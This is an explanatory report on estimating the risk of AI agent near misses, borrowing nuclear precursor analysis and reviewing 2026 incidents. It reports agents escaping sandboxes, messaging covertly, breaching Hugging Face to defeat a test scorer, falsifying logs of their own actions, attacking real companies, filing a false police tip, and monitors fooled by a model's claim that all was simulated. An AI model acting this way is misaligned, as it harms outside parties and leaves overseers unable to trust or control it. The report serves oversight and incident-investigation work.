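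Few reports receive a detailed analysis. Plants filed 165 in 2024, and reviewers screened out 141 using a fixed list of criteria. The remaining 24 included nine precursors, and an inspection identified a tenth, a generator failure that the plant had not reported. Over the decade to 2024, two of the 74 precursors accounted for about 65% of the total estimated risk, which a simple count of precursors would not show.

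### The storm at Duane Arnold

On 10 August 2020 a derecho, a long line of violent thunderstorms, crossed the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa. Winds of over 100 miles an hour damaged all six of the plant's outside power sources, and the reactor shut down automatically. Two emergency diesel generators powered the safety equipment for about 25 hours. Debris clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water, so operators routed the water around it. The generator kept running, and the core was not damaged.

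NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) puts the chance of core damage, given that storm, at 8 in 10,000. The analysts first set the chance of losing outside power to 1 and treated the strainer as clogged and a fire pump as out for maintenance, because all of this had happened. They still gave most of the equipment that had worked a chance of failing. Both generators ran throughout the storm, but the estimate depends heavily on the chance that they could have failed.

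In the most likely path to core damage, both generators and both turbine-driven systems that can pump water into the reactor fail, and nobody restores power within 30 minutes. This path makes up about 35% of the total. NRC's information notice *IN 2021-03* (2021) identifies the same combination of failures as the main source of risk.

The analysts gave a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, with a 5% chance that the true figure is below it and a 5% chance that it is above. The range covers uncertainty about the numbers in the model, such as how often a generator fails, but not choices about how to build the model, so the analysts changed several of those choices one at a time.

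| Assumption | Estimated chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 8 in 10,000 |
| Portable backup equipment left out | 78 in 10,000 |
| Staff five times as likely to make mistakes with that equipment | 19 in 10,000 |
| Staff five times less likely to make them | 5.8 in 10,000 |
| Portable equipment fails ten times as often as permanent equipment | 12 in 10,000 |
| Generator with the bypassed strainer twice as likely to stop running | 15 in 10,000 |

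The portable generators and pumps make by far the largest difference. The plant had them, so it would have been wrong to leave them out, but nobody knew exactly how reliable they were. Early data suggested that portable generators failed to start three to ten times as often as permanent ones. The analysts multiplied the failure rates by three in the main analysis.

The NRC says the storm was the first precursor above 1 in 10,000 since 2012. But the NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* records that the emergency systems kept working and that there were no violations. A near miss can therefore be serious without being anyone's fault, which is a good reason to keep risk estimates separate from decisions about penalties.

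The commission also used the event to examine other plants. NRC's *Summary of Risk Analysis Results and Insights* describes how staff applied a similar storm to models of eight plants of different designs to help decide whether the commission needed to act quickly. An AI regulator could check one developer's blocked escape against other developers' safeguards in the same way, but only if those developers had described their safeguards to it in enough detail.

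### The same arithmetic for a blocked connection

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent in a hacking test tries to connect to another company's server, and the filter blocks it. The safety team wants to know what would have happened if the filter had let the connection through. The team has confirmed that the server was running and that the monitor was on.

If the monitor raises an alarm, an engineer usually shuts the agent down in time but sometimes acts too late. An agent that is still running may try to break into the server, may succeed, and may then copy the owner's files. If an engineer is about to shut the agent down, the team halves the agent's estimated chance of breaking in, because the agent has less time. For each step, the team records a best estimate and the lowest and highest values it finds believable.

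| Step, once the filter has failed | Best estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor raises no alarm | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| After an alarm, the shutdown comes too late | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| The agent tries to break into the server | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| It gets in, if there was no alarm | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| It gets in, if the shutdown was late | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Once in, it copies the files | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
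| **Chance of stolen files** | **0.66%** | **0.005%** | **13%** |

Two paths end with stolen files. If the monitor raises no alarm, the probability is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.006. If it raises one but the shutdown comes too late, the probability is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0006. The total is 0.0066, or about 1 in 150.

That answer assumes the filter failed. In the earlier example of 10,000 runs, the filter let through one attempt in forty. At that rate, the attempt's conditional harm probability is 0.025 × 0.0066, or about 1 in 6,000.

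The bottom row of the table shows how uncertain the best estimate is. The chance of stolen files is about 1 in 19,000 if every step is at its low value and about 1 in 7 if every step is at its high value. The second figure is roughly 2,500 times the first, although no single step's range spans more than a factor of 20.

These extremes overstate the uncertainty, because the team would have to be wrong in the same direction at every step to reach them. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the path without an alarm narrows to roughly 0.03% to 1.8%, a factor of about 50. But some errors are probably related, because a team that underestimates the agent's capabilities will tend to set several of these numbers too low.

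Whether a factor of 50 matters depends on the decision. If a regulator wanted an investigation of anything above 1 in 10,000, the whole of the narrower range would exceed that threshold, and nobody would need a better estimate. A better estimate could matter if the threshold were 1 in 200, because the range includes values on both sides of it. The range for Duane Arnold spanned a factor of 20, but even its lower end was over 50 times the threshold for a precursor at that plant, so any estimate in the range would have classified the event as a precursor.

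The team also has to state how bad the harm would have been and should keep that separate from the probability. A 0.66% chance that one company loses some files calls for a different response from a 0.66% chance that a hospital loses its computers. The NRC avoids this problem because it always calculates the chance of the same outcome, core damage. AI agents can do many kinds of harm, so an investigator would need a short list of outcomes and a separate probability for each.

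### Replaying the event

An AI company can replay an incident, an advantage over nuclear analysts, who cannot repeat the Iowa storm. The company can put a copy of the agent back at the moment before the blocked connection, in a simulated environment with no route to real systems. It can then let the simulated connection succeed, watch what the agent does, and repeat this as many times as its budget allows. Counts of what the agent does can replace some of the guesses in an event tree. The Key Practices suggest a related use, in which a company replays an incident to check that its strengthened controls would have caught it.

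The counts need careful interpretation, especially when they are zero. Suppose the agent steals files in none of 50 replays. If the true chance of theft in each replay is p, the chance of 50 harmless replays in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The standard exact 95% confidence interval for p runs from 0 to 7.1%, because at p = 7.1% the chance of seeing no thefts falls to 2.5%. The replays therefore don't rule out the possibility that one escape in 15 would have ended in theft.

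An investigator who wants only an upper limit can use 5% instead of 2.5%, which gives a limit of 5.8%. A common shortcut, dividing three by the number of replays, gives almost the same answer. The team would need 299 replays without a theft to lower this limit to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

With an event tree, the team can use less computation by starting some replays partway along a path, at points where the next step happens often enough to measure. Fifty runs might begin with the agent already connected to the simulated server. If it tries to break in during 15 of them, the estimate for that step is 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 18% to 45%. Another 50 runs might begin just after a successful break-in, to see how often the agent copies files. The team then multiplies the estimates for each step to get the probability of the whole path. This works only if the agent could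 have reached each starting point with the same history in its working memory.

ExecutiveGov reports that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. This is a serious problem for investigators trying to re-create the exact incident, but less so for those estimating probabilities, because replays measure that variation. A single harmless replay provides very little evidence of what would have happened. Even 50 replays from one starting point cover only that starting point, and the results might differ with a slightly different task or server.

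A bigger worry is that the model may notice the simulation and behave better than it would outside. The replays would then understate the danger, and running more of them would not help. Suppose the agent recognised the simulation in half of the 50 replays and held back each time, which the team probably wouldn't know. Only the other 25 replays would contain any information about theft, so the upper end of the interval should be 13.7% rather than 7.1%.

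The original model may also be gone. If the event took place during training, the weights kept changing afterwards, and the agent three weeks later is in effect a different one. This is why the Key Practices list intermediate versions as evidence. Changes to the surrounding software, such as the tools an agent can use, can also alter its behaviour. A team with only a later version can still run the replays, but it should widen its ranges and explain why.

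Investigators can read the reasoning that many agents write out as they work, but it can leave out what actually determined the agent's behaviour or give a reason that played no part. For example, an agent might write that it intended only to check whether the server was online, even if that wasn't why it acted. Japan's AI Safety Institute lists "unobservable decision rationales" among the problems that existing incident response frameworks don't adequately address.

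The team can partly check an agent's written reasoning by replaying the task. If the agent wrote that it stopped because of one sentence in its instructions, the team can remove that sentence and run the simulated task again. If the agent still stops just as often, the sentence was probably not the reason.

A simulated server has whatever weaknesses its designers gave it, so no number of replays can establish whether the real server would have resisted the agent. Replays also can't establish how quickly the real server's owner would have noticed. The team has to ask the owner, who is outside the company and may not know.

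### The charge of speculation

A fair objection to event trees is that they turn a chain of guesses into a precise-looking number. Most of the table in the invented example was opinion. The objection also applies in part to the NRC's analysis of Duane Arnold, which used placeholder figures for human error with the portable equipment because nobody had yet done the detailed study.

No one can check an estimate of 1 in 1,250 against what happened, since that would take thousands of similar storms, but people can check some of its inputs. Plant operators know how often a generator is out for maintenance, and the NRC's model uses a figure of about 1.5% of the time. An AI company can measure how often its monitor misses a harmless test signal. Most AI safeguards are currently more like the portable equipment at Duane Arnold than the permanent generators, because they are new and few people have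 recorded how often they fail.

Hindsight bias adds to the problem, because people who know how an event ended tend to think the ending was predictable. This makes investigators too harsh after an accident and can make them too lenient after a near miss, as it did the participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments.

One defence is to build the tree before the event. The NRC's analysts used a version of the Duane Arnold model from June 2019, 14 months before the storm, so most of its branches could not have been drawn to fit the outcome. But they then made 13 sets of changes to it. For example, they allowed for staff bypassing a clogged strainer and dropped a requirement that power return within 72 hours. Restoring that requirement would have raised the estimate by 34%. Critics can challenge any of these changes because the analysis lists and explains each one. They would have less to examine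 if an expert had relied on unaided judgment.

The programme's analysts also give no credit for equipment or measures that weren't in place at the time. An operator that claims a backup system would have prevented an accident needs documents showing, among other things, that the procedure already existed, that staff had trained on it and that there would have been time to use it. An AI company that claims an engineer would have stepped in could face the same test. It would have to show that someone was on duty, that the alarm would have reached that person, and that the person could have stopped the agent.

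A more technical and probably more damaging objection is that safeguards can fail from a shared cause. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 100 times. If the failures are unrelated, both fail once in 10,000 times. If a tenth of the failures have a cause that disables both safeguards, both fail about once in 1,000 times, and an analyst who multiplied the two rates would understate the risk tenfold.

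Nuclear analysts have standard ways of including the chance that one cause will disable several safeguards. At Duane Arnold, a storm exposed two strainers to the same debris, so the analysts used figures for environmental events. Those figures imply that about one clogging in eight would affect both strainers.

AI safeguards can also fail together from a shared cause. Two monitors built on the same model may overlook the same behaviour, and one mistaken setting can weaken several layers. The agent itself can be a shared cause, because an agent capable enough to get past one safeguard may also be capable enough to get past another. In the example, the team assumed that the monitor would miss a fifth of the connections that got past the filter. If the team measured that rate on ordinary attempts, the true rate for these connections could be much higher. If it were three-fifths, the chance of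 stolen files would rise from 0.66% to 1.8%.

The remaining criticism is that investigators can determine the answer by choosing which fact to change. This is a fair criticism of analyses that consider only one failed safeguard. It applies much less to a full event tree, in which every safeguard has some chance of failing and the investigator adds up the probabilities of all the harmful paths. The investigator still decides what goes into the tree, but the NRC's analysts did not have to choose between imagining the generators failing and the pumps failing, because their model includes both, separately and together.

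A fixed set of questions narrows that choice further. For AI, every investigator might have to work out what would have happened if each safeguard that held had failed alone, and then if each pair that could plausibly fail from a shared cause had failed together. This would keep the company from skipping an awkward case and a regulator from seeking out the most frightening one. Fixed questions miss new kinds of failure, so the NRC's screening list also has a category for any event that, in the reviewers' experience, could have led to core damage.

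Giving a range avoids false precision, but only for the uncertainties the analysts included. When the NRC left out the portable equipment, the estimate for Duane Arnold was almost four times higher than the top of the published range. A report on an AI near miss would therefore need both a range and a list of the assumptions that affect it most.

Independent review is the strongest of the replies, since a second person may not share the first one's blind spots. At the NRC, a second analyst and a branch chief check every evaluation of a potential precursor, and senior managers also review those above the threshold. Since 2024 the plant's operator has had 30 days to comment on each one. Reviewers at the plant answer set questions, such as whether the analysis describes the event accurately and whether its accident paths match the plant's own. They can rerun the calculation, because every operator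 has access to the model of its plant. The detailed analyses are public, and the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page links to a database of every precursor since the programme began.

Review does not always produce agreement. The documents on the Duane Arnold storm include a formal staff dissent from a separate evaluation, the kind the commission uses to decide how closely to inspect a plant after an event. A recorded disagreement is still more useful to an outsider than a single figure from the company that ran the test.

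An outside reviewer of an AI near miss would have much less to start from. No regulator holds a shared risk model of each developer's safeguards. The Key Practices recommend that people verify the important facts and that companies cross-check them with models from outside the family that caused the event, but the company can do both itself. According to ExecutiveGov, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a five-member federal board, with no regulatory powers, to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. A new technique that one filter happened to stop might count as an emerging risk, though a blocked connection would probably not count as a major incident.

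## What investigators could establish about the 2026 agent escapes

Investigators of the 2026 escapes could usually work out what the agents had done, often in great detail. They found it harder to explain why, and they seldom asked how much worse the escapes could have been.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

On 26 August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on its agents' breach of Hugging Face. The account starts in May, with training tasks that agents couldn't finish without outside files. On 8 May one agent tried and failed to get online through an internal service that supplied software packages, much like the relay in the running example. Other agents then began leaving notes for one another on the service. By 26 May some had used it to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team saw some of this activity.

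On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July heavy agent activity caused the service to fail, and the next day responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took that copy of the service offline, closed the routes it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. A day later agents were online again, through a flaw OpenAI did not know about.

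Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that the company missed several warnings and did not act on them. OpenAI puts it more gently, saying that with hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders of incident response had not yet grasped what the message board meant. Axios' reading seems fair for the June and July alerts, because the responders had established at the time that agents were getting past their controls.

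The failed attempt of 8 May was a near miss. In late May, agents went further and used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials to set up a repository on the site. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July breach.

A duty to report near misses might have helped here, but only with a short deadline. If OpenAI had had 15 days to report the June alert, as California allows for the incidents its law covers, the report could have arrived as late as 12 July, a day after the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Under a 72-hour limit, it would have arrived by 30 June. A regulator would then have had about a week to see a danger that OpenAI's staff had judged tolerable.

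### How two companies matched their records

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them. Dubach, who summarised the company's timeline on his personal site, dates the first recovered action to 9 July. The agents entered the production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

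OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert about a separate intrusion, this time into OpenAI's infrastructure, led its security team to search an outside account that agents had used for storage. The team found Hugging Face credentials there. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because it knew an attacker had taken them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records. Hugging Face had known what the attackers did but not who they were, and OpenAI, which had the records that could identify them, had not known to look.

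OpenAI used those records to establish that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to one group of machines. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to check the main findings.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from the AI safety group Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days over three visits in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased model trained to be persistent,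 and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

The investigators had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the gaps, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR estimates that the final set covered a little over 90% of activity on the board during the main week. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, in which the investigators would have seen only the smaller set.

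Nobody could read that much text in six days, so METR gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free credit for this. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators never caught it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. The report's counts are therefore probably more reliable than its descriptions of what the agents under review were thinking.

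OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions, and it could remove non-public information from the published version. METR says the published version notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. It also admits that, while drafting, it kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators. An investigator with a legal right of entry, as Kara proposes for serious cases, would have less reason to worry about this.

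### What the agents wanted

The two reports differ on why hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could get round this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on any such check.

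METR's explanation is the better supported of the two because it explains why agents that already had answers still joined in. But METR had not seen OpenAI's report when it wrote its own, so neither report responds to the other. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping what it could do. His description fits either explanation.

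A company that thinks its agents want answers will hide the answers, but that would not stop agents that want to deceive a scorer. For those agents, it probably makes more sense to remove tasks that cannot be done honestly. OpenAI's figures support this. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board.

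### How much worse the breach could have been

METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in different circumstances, or how well the safeguards worked. METR had included the first question in an earlier post on what an independent investigation should cover, so it was left out because of the terms of this investigation, not because METR lacked interest.

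According to METR's report, a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, and by that morning every central coordinator METR had identified was gone. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, partly for this reason and partly because the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer. METR does not know why the runs ended. If the cause was a routine time limit or a crash, the attack slowed partly by chance, and an event tree for this breach would need a branch in which the coordinators kept running.

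OpenAI tested some counterfactuals, mostly involving stronger protections. In preliminary experiments, running the models with the instructions and software of its commercial products could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run tested. These results are more useful as evidence about the products than about the next test of hacking skill, because OpenAI turns such protections off to measure what a model can do.

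OpenAI also investigated an attack in which agents had replaced a trusted internal software image with their own version. If OpenAI's systems had then started or restarted one of the test machines that relied on the image, the machine could have run the agents' code automatically. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any machine had loaded the agents' version. This was a near miss within a larger incident. OpenAI identified the one fact that would have had to change and what would have happened next, but did not estimate the probability.

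### Anthropic's search through its old tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic's model, Claude, could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found six runs, the earliest in April, in which Claude models had broken into a total of three organisations. Anthropic had wrongly told the models that these tests were offline simulations.

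In the most serious case, a real company had the same name as the fictional target. The model attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, a model published malicious code that stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic could initially reach had noticed anything.

In its first search, Anthropic used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of training and testing. An automated scan for signs of internet access narrowed these to 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no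 others as serious.

### Rerunning the agents

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It said the models believed that everything they encountered was simulated, and that the newest one stopped once it realised its target was real. In September, the company withdrew part of this account, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

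It changed its mind partly because of experiments. Anthropic restarted the models from chosen points in the original transcripts, altered the evidence in front of them and watched whether they behaved differently. This is counterfactual analysis carried out by experiment. The results varied by model:

- Mythos 5, which had published the malicious code, mostly carried on when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
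- Opus 4.7, which had attacked the company with the same name as its target, went ahead much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack.
- The unreleased research model, the one that had stopped by itself, continued its attack in most of the reruns.

The third result matters most for studying near misses. Anthropic had cited that model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism, but on the new evidence the decision "may have been a lucky outcome". The participants who approved of Dillon and Tinsley's lucky manager made a similar mistake. Anthropic could correct its mistake because it still had the transcript and the model, and could see what usually happened from the same starting point.

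Anthropic also built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. When the company then tested its safeguards against the original incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A different set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's false claim that everything was simulated, so the same error caused both the agent and the safeguard to fail.

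These are still a company's findings about its own models, and Anthropic competes with the firm whose incident it took care to distinguish from its own. In its favour, Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check the analysis, and its revised account is harsher than the first. For example, the revised account includes Opus 4.7's deletion of records, which was not in the July report. Anthropic also signed an agreement for METR to investigate for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

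### Visa forms and a false police tip

PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it first searched for cases as severe as the earlier ones, found none, and then broadened the search. The broader search looked for less serious behaviour, including in tests where the company had given Claude internet access on purpose. The results, which Anthropic published on 9 October, included models submitting forms they should not have and, in two cases that Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) describes, obtaining public data without paying the usual fee.

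Hoefer dated the 20 visa applications to between May and August, but PJ Media reports that a State Department official dated 19 of them to August 2025 and the last to May 2026. Anthropic's report does not name the agency whose real form a model submitted when the practice version failed. Linking that episode to the visa applications is natural, but it requires combining two accounts.

On 18 July another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form and claimed to have seen someone matching the description nearby. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions ruled out creating accounts, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms in general. No detective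 saw the tip because a spam filter caught it, for reasons officials did not explain.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and stopped the test process. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay unacceptable.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* quotes Anthropic as saying that the cases it published in October had "minimal real-world impact". That may well be right, but it leaves open what would have happened if the police's filter had let the tip through. The police would still have vetted the tip, and a detective would have had little to follow up because the model had left the name and contact fields blank. Investigators could learn more by asking the police how often the filter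 passes tips like this one, and by running the same test on a copy of the site to see how often the model invents a witness. Both checks would take little effort. The filter is the only safeguard known to have worked, and Anthropic would have had no control over whether it was running that night.

### The UK institute's live and simulated runs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, carried out 122 runs with agents that had live internet access. In August 2026 it reported that models had hacked real systems during its tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) says the institute had not told the models to stay off the internet. The institute's researchers had records of what the agents did, but were not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", or how far it thought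 the scenario was fictional.

Live runs have the advantage of real targets, but this also means nobody can responsibly repeat them to measure how often things go wrong. In September the institute reported a fully simulated test, which it could repeat. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters against hacking were off for the test.

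A rate like this is the closest available thing to a measured counterfactual, because the testers let the agents act and counted the results. In an event tree, it could replace a guessed probability that an agent able to escape will target someone else's systems.

The 29.2% figure alone does not give the chance that Astra will attack a real company. An analyst would also need to know how often an agent ends up in such a position, and how often the real safeguards and the real target would fail to stop it. If one run in 1,000 put an agent in that position, to use an invented number, 29.2% would become about three attacks in 10,000 runs, before counting any safeguards.

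There is little real data on how often such positions arise. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but it covered different models and tasks. Rep. Casar's office, which has pressed the company for information on behalf of several members of Congress, complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and kinds of test the total covers. Without those details, even this figure is of little use as a base rate.

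An agent's beliefs about its surroundings could make the rate of harmful actions higher or lower in simulation than in the real world. A model may behave better than usual if it suspects a test, or attack more readily if it thinks no one can be hurt. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

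Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. This comparison is probably more reliable than either model's percentage, because the conditions were presumably the same and many of the distortions would affect both models. It would not be more reliable if one model were much better than the other at recognising a simulation.

### How long the companies took to notice

| Event | When it happened | When the AI company found it | Delay | What led to it |
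|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 9 days from the first entry | An alert about a separate intrusion at OpenAI |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | Up to about 3 months | A review after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months | Gathering transcripts for METR |
| Visa applications | August 2025 and May 2026 | Late September 2026 | Up to about 13 months | Probably the wider review |
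| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days | Probably the wider review |

Four of the five rows come from searches of old records, which might never have happened if OpenAI had not gone public in July. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery, as California's does, would not have started until the events in the last column. A company that never searched its records would therefore never miss the deadline, and Anthropic could not have missed it for seven months after the January incident.

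A duty to report near misses therefore needs some duty to look for them. METR has proposed part of this. According to The Decoder, it wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by outsiders. The threshold for searching matters as well as the threshold for reporting. Anthropic found the false tip only after it stopped searching for serious breaches and started searching for minor ones, and its scans began with signs of internet access. A search of that kind could easily miss an agent that tried to get out and failed.

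In August, Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic how many times in the past year an internal model had acted outside its sandbox, used credentials it had not been given, evaded monitoring or changed its own permissions, and how many of those cases anyone outside the company had heard about. According to the follow-up letter, Anthropic did not fully answer.

### What the logs could settle

Anthropic could revise its account of Mythos 5 because it had kept both the transcripts and the model. METR, by contrast, could not use the main model involved in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it also prevented METR from replaying the attack. A law on preserving evidence would have to allow for both containment and investigation,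 perhaps by letting investigators run a deactivated model under tight controls.

Many of METR's transcripts had also lost some activity when the agents' working environments reset, and none recorded the time of each action, so the investigators had to estimate the times. A regulator could address these ordinary record-keeping failures with a short list of required data.

METR also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had falsified the record of its actions. All the cases it found were small, obvious trials, and the agents seemed to be trying to fool the automated scorer rather than human readers. But METR could not rule out having missed subtler changes. OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors.

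Those two statements are hard to reconcile. OpenAI may mean that the agents' preparations remained visible in the logs, which METR also found, or it may have examined different records. Either way, investigators should not rely only on logs that an agent can access. The Hugging Face breach could be checked independently because the victim had kept its own records on its own servers.

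## How many reports there would be, and who would read them

The AI companies found most of the 2026 escapes by searching old records. If the law required such searches, companies would find far more events than anyone has had to review so far. The number they must report depends mainly on the definition. In the example of 10,000 agent runs, different definitions gave totals from zero to 200. Even a sensible definition can produce more reports than the recipients can handle.

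### Why near misses outnumber incidents

An event has to get past every safeguard before it can cause harm, and most don't. As an invented example, suppose agents make 1,000 attempts to leave a sandbox with three safeguards, and each safeguard stops nine in ten of the attempts that reach it. The first stops 900, the second 90 and the third nine, so one agent gets out. If that agent does damage, the company has 999 near misses and one incident.

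If the company then improves each safeguard to stop 19 attempts in 20, it can expect 7,999 near misses for every incident. A high ratio of near misses to incidents can therefore be a sign of good safeguards.

In a hospital or a cockpit, somebody has to notice a near miss and write it down, which keeps the number of reports low. A program that monitors AI agents can record every blocked attempt, and there are a great many runs. Anthropic's widened search covered about 481 million transcripts. Copies of one model also tend to behave alike, so if one agent finds a flaw in a software relay, thousands of others may find it too. If each agent had been counted separately, the Hugging Face breach would have produced about 700 reports.

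### How many flags would be real

When real near misses are rare, even a monitor with a small error rate can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. In an invented example, a developer runs its agents a million times a month, and one run in 10,000 contains a real near miss, which makes 100 near misses. The monitor catches 90 of them, but it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless runs, which adds about 5,000 false alarms. Only 1.8% of the roughly 5,090 flags are real near misses.

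The general formula is:

share of flags that are real = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the proportion of runs that contain a real near miss, s is the proportion of those the monitor catches, and f is the proportion of harmless runs it flags by mistake. With b and s as above, the result depends heavily on f.

| Harmless runs flagged by mistake | False alarms a month | Real near misses flagged | Share of flags that are real |
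|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 90 | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

Making the monitor more sensitive would barely raise the share of flagged runs that are real near misses. If it caught all 100 near misses and still flagged 0.5% of harmless runs, that share would rise only to 2.0%.

Anthropic's search had a far lower base rate. Its scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million transcripts, more than any team of people could have read, and turned up one serious incident for every 2.3 million of them. The low yield is unsurprising because the scan wasn't looking for harm.

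The regulator's workload depends heavily on who checks the flags. If the developer in the example forwards all of them, the regulator receives 5,090 reports a month from one company. If the developer's staff check them first and discard the false alarms, the regulator receives about 90, but has to trust the staff's judgement about the rest.

### When reports arrive faster than people can read them

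Suppose a reporting agency has five reviewers, each of whom can deal with 20 reports a week. Together they can read 100. If more than 100 arrive each week, the backlog grows steadily:

backlog after t weeks = (reports arriving per week − reports read per week) × t

The table shows the position after a year, if reviewers read the reports in the order they came in. All the numbers are invented.

| Reports arriving each week | Backlog after a year | Wait for a report that arrives then |
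|---|---|---|
| 90 | None | Under a week |
| 110 | 520 | About 5 weeks |
| 150 | 2,600 | 26 weeks |
| 1,175 (every flag from the developer above) | 55,900 | Nearly 11 years |

Even the case in the second row would defeat the purpose of a short deadline. With a 72-hour limit, a report of OpenAI's June alert would have arrived 11 days before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. With a two-week queue, nobody would have read it until the agents were already in. An agency that falls behind by ten reports a week has a two-week queue after 20 weeks.

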